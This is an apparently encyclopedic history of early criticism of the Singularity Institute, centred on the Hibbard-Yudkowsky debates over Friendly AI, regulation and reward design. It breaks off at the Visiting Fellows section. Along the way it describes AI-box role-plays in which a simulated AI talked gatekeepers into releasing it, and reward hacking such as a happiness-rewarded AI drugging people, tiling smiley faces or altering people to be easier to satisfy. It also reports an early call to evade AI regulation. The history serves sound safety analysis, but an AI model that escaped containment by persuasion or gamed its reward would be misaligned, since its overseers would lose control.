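# Criticism of the Singularity Institute and other early AI safety groups: research strategy, staffing and insularity

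## What the early AI safety groups were and what they planned to do

Between 2000 and 2012, a few very small organisations argued that machines more intelligent than people might one day destroy humanity, and that somebody should work out in advance how to prevent it. The first and most outspoken was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It had a handful of staff and a very ambitious plan. From early on it also had critics who knew it well, including fellow futurists, people trying to build AI, economists, donors and, later, the charity evaluator GiveWell.

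### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The institute grew out of transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to push back the biological limits on human life, especially ageing and limited intelligence. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) traces the desire for new capacities to prehistoric burials and treats it as being as old as the species. The organised movement is much younger. Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and, in the early 1990s, the Extropy Institute, which held what the AI researcher Ben Goertzel regards as the first explicitly transhumanist conferences (Goertzel, 2010, *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More*).

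Much of the discussion happened by email, and some of it was about politics. In the October 1997 thread *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) withdrew his claim that Extropians by definition favoured something like anarcho-capitalism, a society with markets and no state. He still wondered whether they had to believe that something broadly like libertarianism was good. In the same thread, More (1997) maintained that shared attitudes and values made someone an Extropian, rather than any doctrine about government. Still, distrust of government reappears in the Singularity Institute's first plan.

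Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the Extropians' list. Of the movement's ideas, both cared most about the possibility that a machine able to improve machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". The British mathematician I. J. Good had suggested this in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the word "Singularity" for the moment when something more intelligent than people takes over the course of events. In 1999 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to bring this about, and in February 2000 he started another, SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from his scale ranking futurist ideas by how much they startle people. In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta. According to MIRI's own history, the institute's original goal was to speed up progress towards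 smarter-than-human AI.

### The first plan: a seed AI by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) came out on 1 January 2000, half a year before there was an institute to carry it out. It proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes human ability. Yudkowsky wanted it preferably by 2005 and no later than 2010, which he considered the probable deadline rather than the likely date. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that AI was the best candidate for producing a mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe, so AI had to come first.

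He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project to write with realistic funding. Volunteers around the world would therefore develop the core of the AI as open-source software, as programmers had done with Linux. Companies would adopt it because it made their own software cheaper to write and debug, and the industry that grew up around it would supply improvements. A non-profit would fund the first prototype and, eventually, the final project on rented supercomputers. The non-profit would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people.

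He also expected some of the public to recoil. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, or "evade those regulations if they are successful". If American law became too much of an obstacle, the open-source project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

By September 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky had declared large parts of this plan obsolete. He now doubted that he needed an AI industry, dropped the open-source method, and gave the design of the seed AI to a private research team. Flare, a programming language from the old plan, survived for a while. Later critics would attack the use of a small, closed team. Yudkowsky's stated reason for it was that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources, and he did not mention safety.

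### From building AI to fearing it

In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would work out for itself what was right and do it. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how this belief began to weaken. His reasoning had left aside the possibility that life has no meaning and nothing is right, and it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even then. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project Atkins might regret. So he began to consider how programmers could write a morality into an AI, as a patch on a theory he otherwise thought sound.

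Within a year the patch had become a treatise of nearly book length. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for AI that helps people and does not harm them, from the point where it can make plans in the real world and however advanced it becomes after that. The term describes outward behaviour and does not imply human feelings of friendship. He also did not want a list of rules. He responded to the sceptic's story of an AI that, asked to solve a famous mathematical problem, turns the solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity along the way. The story works, he wrote, only because everyone in the audience already knows that this would be unfriendly. He argued that if an AI could fully understand whatever in people makes that judgement, designers might not have to trade usefulness against safety. At best, such an AI would do the friendly thing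 even where all its programmers had got it wrong.

That is a goal much more than a method for reaching it, though the treatise goes on to propose a good deal of architecture. Fellow futurists liked it. Goertzel, later a critic, and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler each supplied an admiring quotation for its front pages. *Wired* had already profiled its 21-year-old author in McCullagh (2001), *Making HAL Your Pal*.

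The sharper break came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he looked back at his earlier AI proposals, saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them, and realised he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, from the same series, he described his 2001 self as giving ground only gradually and finding new justifications for the same plan.

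He was recalling these events years later and drawing a lesson for other AI builders, so the turning points may have been less tidy than he describes. But the overall direction is fairly clear. In 2000 nanotechnology was considered the thing most likely to kill everyone. By 2005 Wikipedia's article on the institute described its main donors as people who saw rogue AI as a greater threat than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons.

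Although the institute had come to regard AI chiefly as a danger, it still hoped to build one itself. The same 2005 article gives its goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and then software that implements it, and the mission statements that Timelines Wiki collected mention a safe, self-improving AI until 2012.

### Why Friendliness had to come first

Put together from Yudkowsky's writings of these years, the argument runs roughly as follows.

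1. Sooner or later someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Computers keep getting faster, and a builder need not care about safety to succeed.
2. An AGI that can improve its own design may go from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence too fast for people to respond. This is a "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky's reasons in 2001 included repeated self-improvement, the ease of adding hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. He called it possible, not certain.
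3. People cannot count on controlling such a machine by confining it, deceiving it or keeping it stupid. A cautious designer assumes that all of these will fail.
4. It will not be kind by default. It will have only the complex tendencies its makers put there, so empathy is no more automatic than malice, and few of the possible designs would do what people want.
5. A mistake is therefore an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and nobody gets a second try. So a team that understands the problem has to solve Friendliness, and know that it has solved it, before anyone switches on an AGI.

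A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* summarized the resulting policy as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then building a powerful AGI.

Yudkowsky offered a rough demonstration of the third step in two role-plays in 2002. In each, he played an imprisoned AI talking to a volunteer gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper let the AI out. Two role-plays among acquaintances are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they give some reason to be less sure that a person could simply refuse.

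He knew the obvious objection to the fifth step, that careless teams will get there first while the careful one is thinking. He had once made it himself. By 2008 his answer was that a team can be the best in the field and still kill everyone, so the weakness of its rivals is no reason to go ahead before it knows that doing so is safe. In December 2002 he had also written that he would like to see organisations work on raising human intelligence instead, but that this would take at least a hundred million dollars a year, and people were not giving the problem that much attention.

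The argument depends heavily on a hard takeoff. If AI took decades to go from human to superhuman ability, builders could find and correct mistakes along the way, and the case for having a finished theory beforehand would be much weaker. Even if some competent team must do this work, it doesn't follow that the Singularity Institute was that team, so someone could accept all five steps and still want to fund another group.

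### What the institute did until 2012

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI in 2016, understood that for several years MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had mainly set out the problems of AI safety in public writing, sought to influence intellectuals, and co-hosted a conference. The institute also produced papers. It followed *Creating Friendly AI* with a long paper on the structure of general intelligence in 2002 and "Collective Volition" in 2004. "Collective Volition" proposed that an AI should work out what people would truly prefer and take that as its guide. Yudkowsky also wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008.

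The institute first held its conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006, together with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It then held one a year from 2007 to 2012, in the San Francisco area or New York. The second drew about 600 people, according to Reason magazine (2007). Talks covered robotics, brain–computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI, so a visitor might have left with only a vague idea of what worried the organisers. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation.

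Less Wrong probably reached more people. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started, and in 2009 he launched Less Wrong as a community site about reasoning. His essays on the two sites, known as the Sequences, total about a million words. By the end of 2010, Less Wrong had received more than a million visitors. MIRI counts this writing as field-building, a way of finding people who might later work on the problem. The institute's readers also used the site to argue with it in public.

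The institute's money came from a few people. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that he was not counting on small donations and hoped for money from Silicon Valley millionaires. Atkins funded the institute's start. In the winter of 2005–06 Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's gifts, and he went on giving for years. A Less Wrong reader with no tie to the institute went through its tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). The reader had expected a broad base of small donors but found that Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell had together given $323,000 in 2007 alone. Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, became a major donor at the end of 2010.

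### The Oxford institute, and who drew the criticism

People most often compared the Singularity Institute with the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford University in 2005 with Bostrom as director and closed in 2024. Bostrom had joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in 2004, and the two institutes shared the credit for Less Wrong. But the Oxford institute was part of a philosophy faculty, got about half its money from the university, and studied a wider range of subjects, including drugs and devices to improve human thinking.

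In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, a Less Wrong contributor who was deciding where to donate, compared the two groups' output in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. Sotala (2011) counted 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and 15 papers and talks from the Singularity Institute. Other writers had cited the Oxford articles 59 times and the Singularity Institute's output once. The groups had similar incomes, about $711,000 for Oxford in the year to September 2009 and $628,000 for the Singularity Institute in calendar 2009.

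The gap is real, but it overstates the difference in work on AI. A single paper on cognitive enhancement accounted for 39 of the 59 citations, and a commenter pointed out that several of the Oxford researchers did not seem to work on existential risk at all. Sotala thought the Sequences might matter more than everything else on either list, but could not see how to measure that. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director two months later, called the two groups complementary because Oxford had credibility and peer-reviewed papers, while the Institute was free to do odd things that brought in new people.

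Nearly all the surviving criticism from these years concerns only the Singularity Institute, but that does not show that the Oxford group, or the few others that appeared before 2012, did better work. The Singularity Institute was more exposed to criticism than a university research centre is, because it argued on mailing lists and a website where readers could reply the same day, and it asked many of those readers for money.

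The critics objected to different things. Some attacked the research plan, arguing that the case for solving Friendliness first was wrong or that nobody could carry the plan out. Others doubted whether Yudkowsky and the colleagues he chose had the ability, training or openness to outsiders that the job required. There were also complaints about management, meaning how the institute kept its accounts, set its priorities and reported to donors, and a new director could address these without changing the theory. A single critic often raised more than one kind of objection. In February 2011 GiveWell (2011) told the institute that it had seen few decisive answers to the institute's arguments, and said in the same message that it had little sense of whether this was the right team. It added that the lack of answers might only mean that the people best placed to give them were ignoring the institute.

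## Bill Hibbard's case for politics and regulation, 2003 to 2006

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote software for visualizing scientific data, was an early and persistent critic of the institute, though he shared much of the institute's fear of advanced AI. A short biography by the Lifeboat Foundation describes his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* as a warning that superintelligent machines could make people radically unequal, and as a call for a political movement to prevent this. He agreed that somebody had to settle an AI's values in advance, but he did not think a small group of researchers would get to do it.

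Hibbard (2001) had already sketched a design in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earns a reward. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire what those machines had learned into a more intelligent machine as its reward, so that it would in effect love everybody. Hibbard warned against rewarding average happiness alone, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He expected voters to support a law requiring such machines, much as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

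In a debate with Hibbard on SL4 in December 2002, Yudkowsky argued that a system run on rewards would break down as soon as it could rewrite itself, because its current goals would give it reason to delete whatever might change them. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was picturing a crude system without a model of the world, and that a better one would foresee what a change would do to its values.

### The critique of May 2003

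In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) made four objections to *Creating Friendly AI* and the shorter accompanying guidelines. He posted the critique on 9 May to SL4 and a list for AGI researchers.

Hibbard's longest criticism concerned politics. Yudkowsky had written that any rules Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". He also thought they were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard thought history gave little reason to trust the good intentions of individuals, and he did not expect the researchers to be in charge anyway.

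Hibbard wrote that individuals, many of them well-meaning, would probably have the breakthrough ideas. But they would publish the ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or a government would seize the work and forbid publication, as had happened in cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, and the computers' owners would choose what the AIs were rewarded for. A company would choose profit, and a government political and military power. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement, working through elected government and an agency with enforcement powers, could make such owners build AIs that served everyone.

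Hibbard also objected to the guidelines' vague wording, because a rich organisation could interpret it to suit itself. The guidelines described how an AI would learn its own highest goal using words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and he could find no rigorous standard for any of them.

He had the same worry about the definition of Friendliness. The AI was supposed to know most of humanity well enough to distinguish what all human minds share, what varies between them and what is purely personal, and then to work out an altruistic morality from the first two. Only a superintelligence could do that. Until it became one, the AI would have to learn from some other set of rewards, which the treatise left to the programmers.

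His last objection was that the institute's model of intelligence relied on Bayesian reasoning, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, and neglected learning from the senses and from reward. Two days later Hibbard said he had meant that the institute, working from an incomplete model of intelligence, had filled its theory of safety with things that any intelligent machine would do anyway. For example, the guidelines required an AI to model the process that had created it, but he argued that a machine that couldn't do that would not be very intelligent.

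### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered within a day and conceded almost all of the criticism about undefined words. He called the treatise "confessedly incomplete" and agreed it was alarming that he had no full specification. He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and the computations it could perform. He also accepted that the theory needed to explain how to teach a young AI. In the meantime, he said, such an AI should stay out of the real world and, if it had to act, might as well do what its programmer said. Three years later he could hardly think of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct.

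Yudkowsky rejected Hibbard's reason for wanting precision. He thought no wording could force Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it, since even willing people would struggle to understand the method. He also disagreed with Hibbard about learning, holding that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning and that non-Bayesian reasoning was probably mathematically impossible. Hibbard objected that he had never claimed to have a non-Bayesian method.

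Yudkowsky thought political struggles over an AI's values were only fights over "who gets to commit suicide", because the danger was accident rather than malice. In his view, anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity, and anyone who knew less would get a machine that did something they didn't intend.

That is a good answer to someone who assumes that AIs do what they are told, but a weaker one to Hibbard, because people who can build a fair AI may not want to. Yudkowsky addressed this by saying he found it hard to believe that anyone who mastered such a difficult art would use it for something "so small and mean". He may be right, but his answer relies on trusting the builders' character, which is what Hibbard had objected to.

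Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- Their power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same designs.
- No AI improves itself rapidly and leaves the rest behind.
- Giving an AI a morality is easy.
- Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
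- Some of the choices in a design matter enough to society, and are clear enough to officials, to be worth a vote.

Hibbard denied holding several of the views attributed to him. He said he had never claimed that the goals were short-term or that safe AI was easy, and that his book discussed how AIs would evolve. He did maintain that powerful organisations would get hold of any essential algorithm. He also noted that government employees inspect nuclear power stations, which are complex.

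The comparison with nuclear power does not quite work, because inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like. Yudkowsky had just said that he could not write rules that would make an AI project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the same rules. When other list members took up the point, Hibbard proposed making designers responsible for satisfying the inspectors, but that only helps if somebody has a test the designers could pass.

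Some of the disagreement, as Goertzel suggested at the time, was about how quickly AI would advance. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and a sudden rise in intelligence, because good judgement takes a lot of experience. He thought the public would notice and react during those years. Yudkowsky said he was worried only about AIs capable of a hard takeoff and might treat the rest as ordinary politics. But if the first machine capable of a hard takeoff decides everything, Hibbard's question of who owns it matters more, unless Yudkowsky was right that no owner could get what they asked for.

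Another list member, Durant Schoon, defended the institute's approach by arguing that an AI that understood why it had its values could reconstruct them if something corrupted them, whereas values fixed by a programmer could not be repaired in this way. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. To judge some values good, an AI must already have a standard, and somebody has to choose that standard. This seems right, and Schoon's defence does not answer it.

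### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that he believed would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard did so three days later. He said he had no experience of law or politics and was proposing rules because having none was dangerous, not because he was confident in his own. His draft required any device that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. He guessed that N should be about 10<sup>15</sup>, 25 times the speed of the large supercomputer he gave as an example. Experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness. People could apply for exemptions for harmless programs above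 the limit.

He described a strict and a milder way of enforcing it. Under the strict one, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. The authorities would enforce this through chip factories, because there were few of them. Any chip faster than about 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second would contain a mechanism that shut it down if someone used it in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Hibbard had publicly opposed a similar mechanism for protecting copyright. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear energy. The milder version also allowed licensed private projects, with inspectors inside the design teams.

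Hibbard acknowledged that the plan could fail if someone reached human-level intelligence with 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit, or if a dictator bought a million games consoles and hired some gifted designers.

Yudkowsky replied the same day and criticized the reward in Hibbard's design. He wrote that a drug that made people euphoric would satisfy it, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. The design would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people, and then it would kill everyone. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's own architecture. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would come to associate happiness with family, freedom, health and useful work, just as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said that he valued the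 sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The objection to the reward was serious, and Hibbard later had to come back to it. But he had met the challenge as Yudkowsky had worded it, with a rule specific enough to argue about. Yudkowsky's objection also did not apply to half of the draft, since a limit on large learning machines, control of chip factories, licences and inspectors could all exist without the clause about happiness. Yudkowsky had himself given a reason for such controls when he wrote in his first reply that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because with enough computing power people might create an AI by brute force without understanding it. Neither of them seems to have followed this up, though many years later MIRI itself called for government action.

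### The charge of contempt

Hibbard concluded that the institute despised democracy because it despised the public. Its attitude reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to act for humanity while looking down on ordinary people always cause misery once they have power.

Hibbard cited a message in which Samantha Atkins, a contributor to SL4, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so they did not deserve his faith. He also cited a message in which Yudkowsky wrote that democracy confers an "illusion of infallibility" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

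Atkins's message is fair evidence of what people on the list were like, but weak evidence about the institute. Yudkowsky's is harder to dismiss. He was hardly singling out voters, since he was just as scathing about AI researchers who did not understand what they were building. His doubts about what Congress could understand were also reasonable. But Hibbard had separately argued that people ought to consent to a change this large, and Yudkowsky's reply about competence does not address that argument.

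### Collective Volition and the race to be first

In 2004 "Collective Volition" replaced the institute's old definition of Friendliness. Under it, a very powerful but unconscious process would first work out people's true preferences, and any superintelligence would come afterwards. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that this was an improvement and that it dropped the old definition's undefined words. He thought it was close to his own idea of combining everybody's happiness into one reward, except that he wanted people and machines to keep influencing each other, while Yudkowsky's process would work out a "final" answer in advance.

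Hibbard's political objection had become sharper. Yudkowsky advised people not to fight over the design. Hibbard took this to mean that they should support the institute and hope it finished before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison. As a precedent, he cited the case of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. But he also noted that the government had more or less given up suppressing such work, which makes the precedent a mixed one.

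Hibbard made a better point about the proposal's main safeguard, which was that the process would not create a superintelligence if it could not find a reliable collective wish. This would offer little protection if only the institute held back, and Hibbard asked what would stop somebody else from creating a superintelligence by other means.

Hibbard's technical objections varied in strength. He asked again what would reward the system while it was still learning, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky ridiculed systems that recognised happiness while assuming that his own could recognise screams. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against the institute's hope of proving that an AI's main goal would never change. The theorem shows that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove every true statement. It does not show that a statement about an AI's goal would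 be one of the unprovable ones, though systems that reason about the soundness of their own proofs do run into related limits.

In May 2006, around the time of the first Singularity Summit, Hibbard sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If it did not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? The institute's beliefs about a hard takeoff at the time, and its stated aim of writing the software itself, suggest that the answer to the first part was uncomfortably close to yes, although Yudkowsky would have said that the AI was to act for humanity, not the institute.

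### The smiling faces

The following month they argued about Hibbard's own design. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft of one of his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which quoted the 2001 column as an example of technical failure, where an AI runs its program faithfully but the program does not do what its author thinks. He asked whether an AI with such rewards would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces if it became powerful enough.

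Hibbard objected that the chapter's discussion of a failed army neural network had nothing to do with his proposal. He also said that the chapter assumed a superintelligence could not tell a smiley face from a person, and that it ignored the change he had made in 2004, when he gave up fixed recognition of happiness. In the newer design, one part of the AI would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and another part would learn how to make them happy.

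Yudkowsky said he had picked Hibbard because the book's editors wanted named examples and he had found this one in a peer-reviewed AI journal, though it was actually a column in a graphics magazine. He offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response. He also thought Hibbard was imagining an AI that would read its own program, see that it was foolish and reject it, when the AI is itself the program. A young AI could not make molecular smiley faces, he argued, so nobody would correct it for counting them as smiles, and by the time it could make them, it would be too late to correct it.

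Hibbard then repudiated the fixed version and asked for a harder test, listing six features a fair example should have. For instance, the AI would recognise people as accurately as people do, and it would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

Yudkowsky made his fullest argument on 12 June, writing that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as someone else would want. In his example, an AI learns from three pictures of smiles marked "plus" and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". It later meets new smiles, galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. The AI can easily distinguish a smiley face from a human smile, but the rules "only human smiles are plus" and "smiles and smiley faces are plus" fit the original examples equally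 well. The new pictures don't show which rule the programmer meant, and more intelligence does not supply that missing information. The story of an army network meant to detect tanks, which instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, made the same point.

Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would classify things as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He also argued that reinforcement learning was a general framework, so the failure of one algorithm proved nothing about it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a public summary, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason" for imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

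Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. A machine can know exactly what people mean by a smile and still pursue something else. Hibbard's newer design doesn't remove the difficulty, because the AI now needs to know what counts as agreement, and Yudkowsky had already suggested tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". But Hibbard also had a fair complaint. He had asked whether reinforcement learning *must* produce an unfriendly AI, and Yudkowsky's example shows only that training can leave room for one. How likely an AI is to learn the bad rule depends on the learning method and the training examples, and neither of them had a way to measure that likelihood in 2006.

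Yudkowsky later retold the story in *Magical Categories* as a general lesson for AI builders. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* later defended Hibbard's side and questions what "intelligence" can mean if a superintelligent machine behaves this way.

### What each side had revised by 2012

Hibbard later found a fault in his own design. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would alter the people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and declared the smiley-face argument moot.

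Hibbard's opponents had already pointed out the fault he admitted. In May 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned a drug, and Schoon imagined an invasion of tiny robots that would keep everybody blissful. Hibbard told Schoon that an intelligent AI would learn that drugs do not make people happy in the long run. This is true of existing drugs and people, but the AI might change both.

Hibbard later worked on the mathematics of AI safety. His paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes an AI that first builds a model of its environment and then scores outcomes within that model, so that it gains nothing by tampering with its reward signal. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he proposed having people as they are at one time judge outcomes at another time, so that the AI has no incentive to change the people who judge.

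The institute's position had also changed by 2012. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) contains messages the two exchanged from April to July, a few months after Muehlhauser became executive director. Hibbard said he was less afraid of an AI that failed to learn human values than of one that knew the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everybody else for them. Yudkowsky had said in 2003 that there was nothing to fight over, but Muehlhauser called the political problem very hard and was not sure that the technical one was harder.

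Hibbard and Muehlhauser made less progress on the technical side. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn what humans value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", a point Yudkowsky had made in 2006. When Muehlhauser asked why Hibbard worried less about the technical problem, Hibbard cited different intuitions and said he had no proof of a solution. He also argued that every reasonable person regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so an AI that combined people's values even roughly would avoid it.

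Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many would prefer extinction to the world as it is, at least if extinction came without much suffering. He also objected that nobody had defined "human" precisely enough for a machine. Hibbard changed "maximally" bad to "nearly" maximally bad and dropped his claim that a "broad" range of methods would do. A reader commented that the two had talked past each other. In the reader's view, Hibbard was right that a machine could learn human values, but the hard part was making it act on them.

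The two sides had partly switched positions on slowing AI down. Hibbard, who had once drafted controls on every powerful chip, now thought slowing progress was impossible because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and doctors all wanted AI to advance. Muehlhauser thought it very difficult but not impossible. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to hold back, or getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared that this might start an arms race. He also doubted that the public could make wise decisions about such a complicated subject, and added that experts might do no better. Hibbard replied that the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements had all had some success with the same public. He also warned that even a proven design for safe AI would leave the political problem of getting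 everyone to use it, and Muehlhauser offered no plan for that.

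## Recruitment and the charge of insularity, 2002 to 2010

Hibbard doubted that a small group of researchers would get to choose a superintelligence's values. The Singularity Institute's more immediate problem was that it had not yet assembled such a group. It spent much of the decade looking for a few people who could design and write a Friendly AI, and it set its standard so high that many sympathetic readers decided they had nothing to offer. Most of those who joined had found the institute through Yudkowsky's writing, so critics wondered whether anyone inside would tell him when he was wrong.

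### The seed AI programmers

Around 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a web page for would-be recruits called "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer". He asked for exceptional ability and commitment, and warned that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Readers were still complaining about the page in December 2009, in the comments on a Less Wrong recruiting post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. One said that it "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". Several said that it had discouraged them from offering help and left them thinking that the institute wanted geniuses, donors and a very few less talented programmers. Another reader said that the page always brought to mind Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but supposed that Yudkowsky had meant to set a lower minimum.

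Yudkowsky answered that the page was for people who wanted to join the "Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not for everyone who might work at the institute. He agreed that the page needed updating. He also said Anna Salamon, who had written the recruiting post, could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

The institute set a high standard because it believed that nobody would get a second try, so a fairly good team that went ahead would be worse than no team at all. Yudkowsky also kept meeting people who thought the problem was easy. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled an eager volunteer who could not accept that he "didn't have a hope". The man said that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding help. Yudkowsky commented that people find it hard to distinguish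 levels of ability above their own.

That may well be true, but it also applies to Yudkowsky. Somebody choosing the most gifted team in the world must either be more gifted than the candidates or have outside evidence of what they can do. Yudkowsky did look for such evidence in recruits, and said in 2009 that an Olympiad record would help get his attention. Nobody had comparable evidence of his own ability to design AI, because the institute had not built an AI that anyone could test.

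### Flare and Java

The institute had tried to build some of the tools its programmers would need. In July 2001 it launched Flare, the programming language left over from Yudkowsky's first plan, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. Yudkowsky considered existing tools inadequate for AI, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), and wanted a language that would let an AI examine and alter its own source code.

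The Singularity Institute (2001) called Flare the first "annotative" language. Flare would store both programs and their data as XML, a text format that puts each item inside labelled tags. A programmer, or eventually the AI, could then attach new information to any part of a program without breaking the rest. Lisp, an older language, also stores programs and data in the same form, but uses lists.

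The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) begins under the heading "Earth needs Flare" and predicts that Flare, a programming language, will solve problems that no other language realistically could. The institute later abandoned it. A joking entry on the wiki for Tcl, another programming language, reads that Flare "never got any love from anyone, and then it died". There is little sign that outsiders ever adopted Flare.

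The page for seed AI programmers said that the team would probably work in Java, a standard commercial language. Several readers in 2009 thought this choice was at odds with the demand for extraordinary programmers. One compared it to announcing a time machine and adding that the supplies would come from Target. Another argued that programmers of more than genius level would simply write their own language, and a third replied that doing so usually diverts a project's effort into building tools. Flare is some evidence for the third reader's view.

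Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a fast programming language, other than C++, that large companies had tested well. He laughed at his earlier expectation that he would start coding within a few years. By 2009 he thought the choice of language hardly mattered, because "AI is not a coding problem".

The institute's needs had changed greatly. In 2001 it was asking for programmers and building a programming language for them. By 2009 it lacked a theory for them to implement, and people who can produce such a theory are much harder to find than good programmers. When others questioned whether Yudkowsky could judge programming talent, one of his defenders on Less Wrong replied that he could ask a well-known programmer to help him hire, and that writing the code would be easy compared with working out the theory.

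### The Visiting Fellows

In the summer of 2009, fifteen Less Wrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California, to work on the institute's projects. That December the institute began taking Visiting Fellows all year round. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, listed what they might do:

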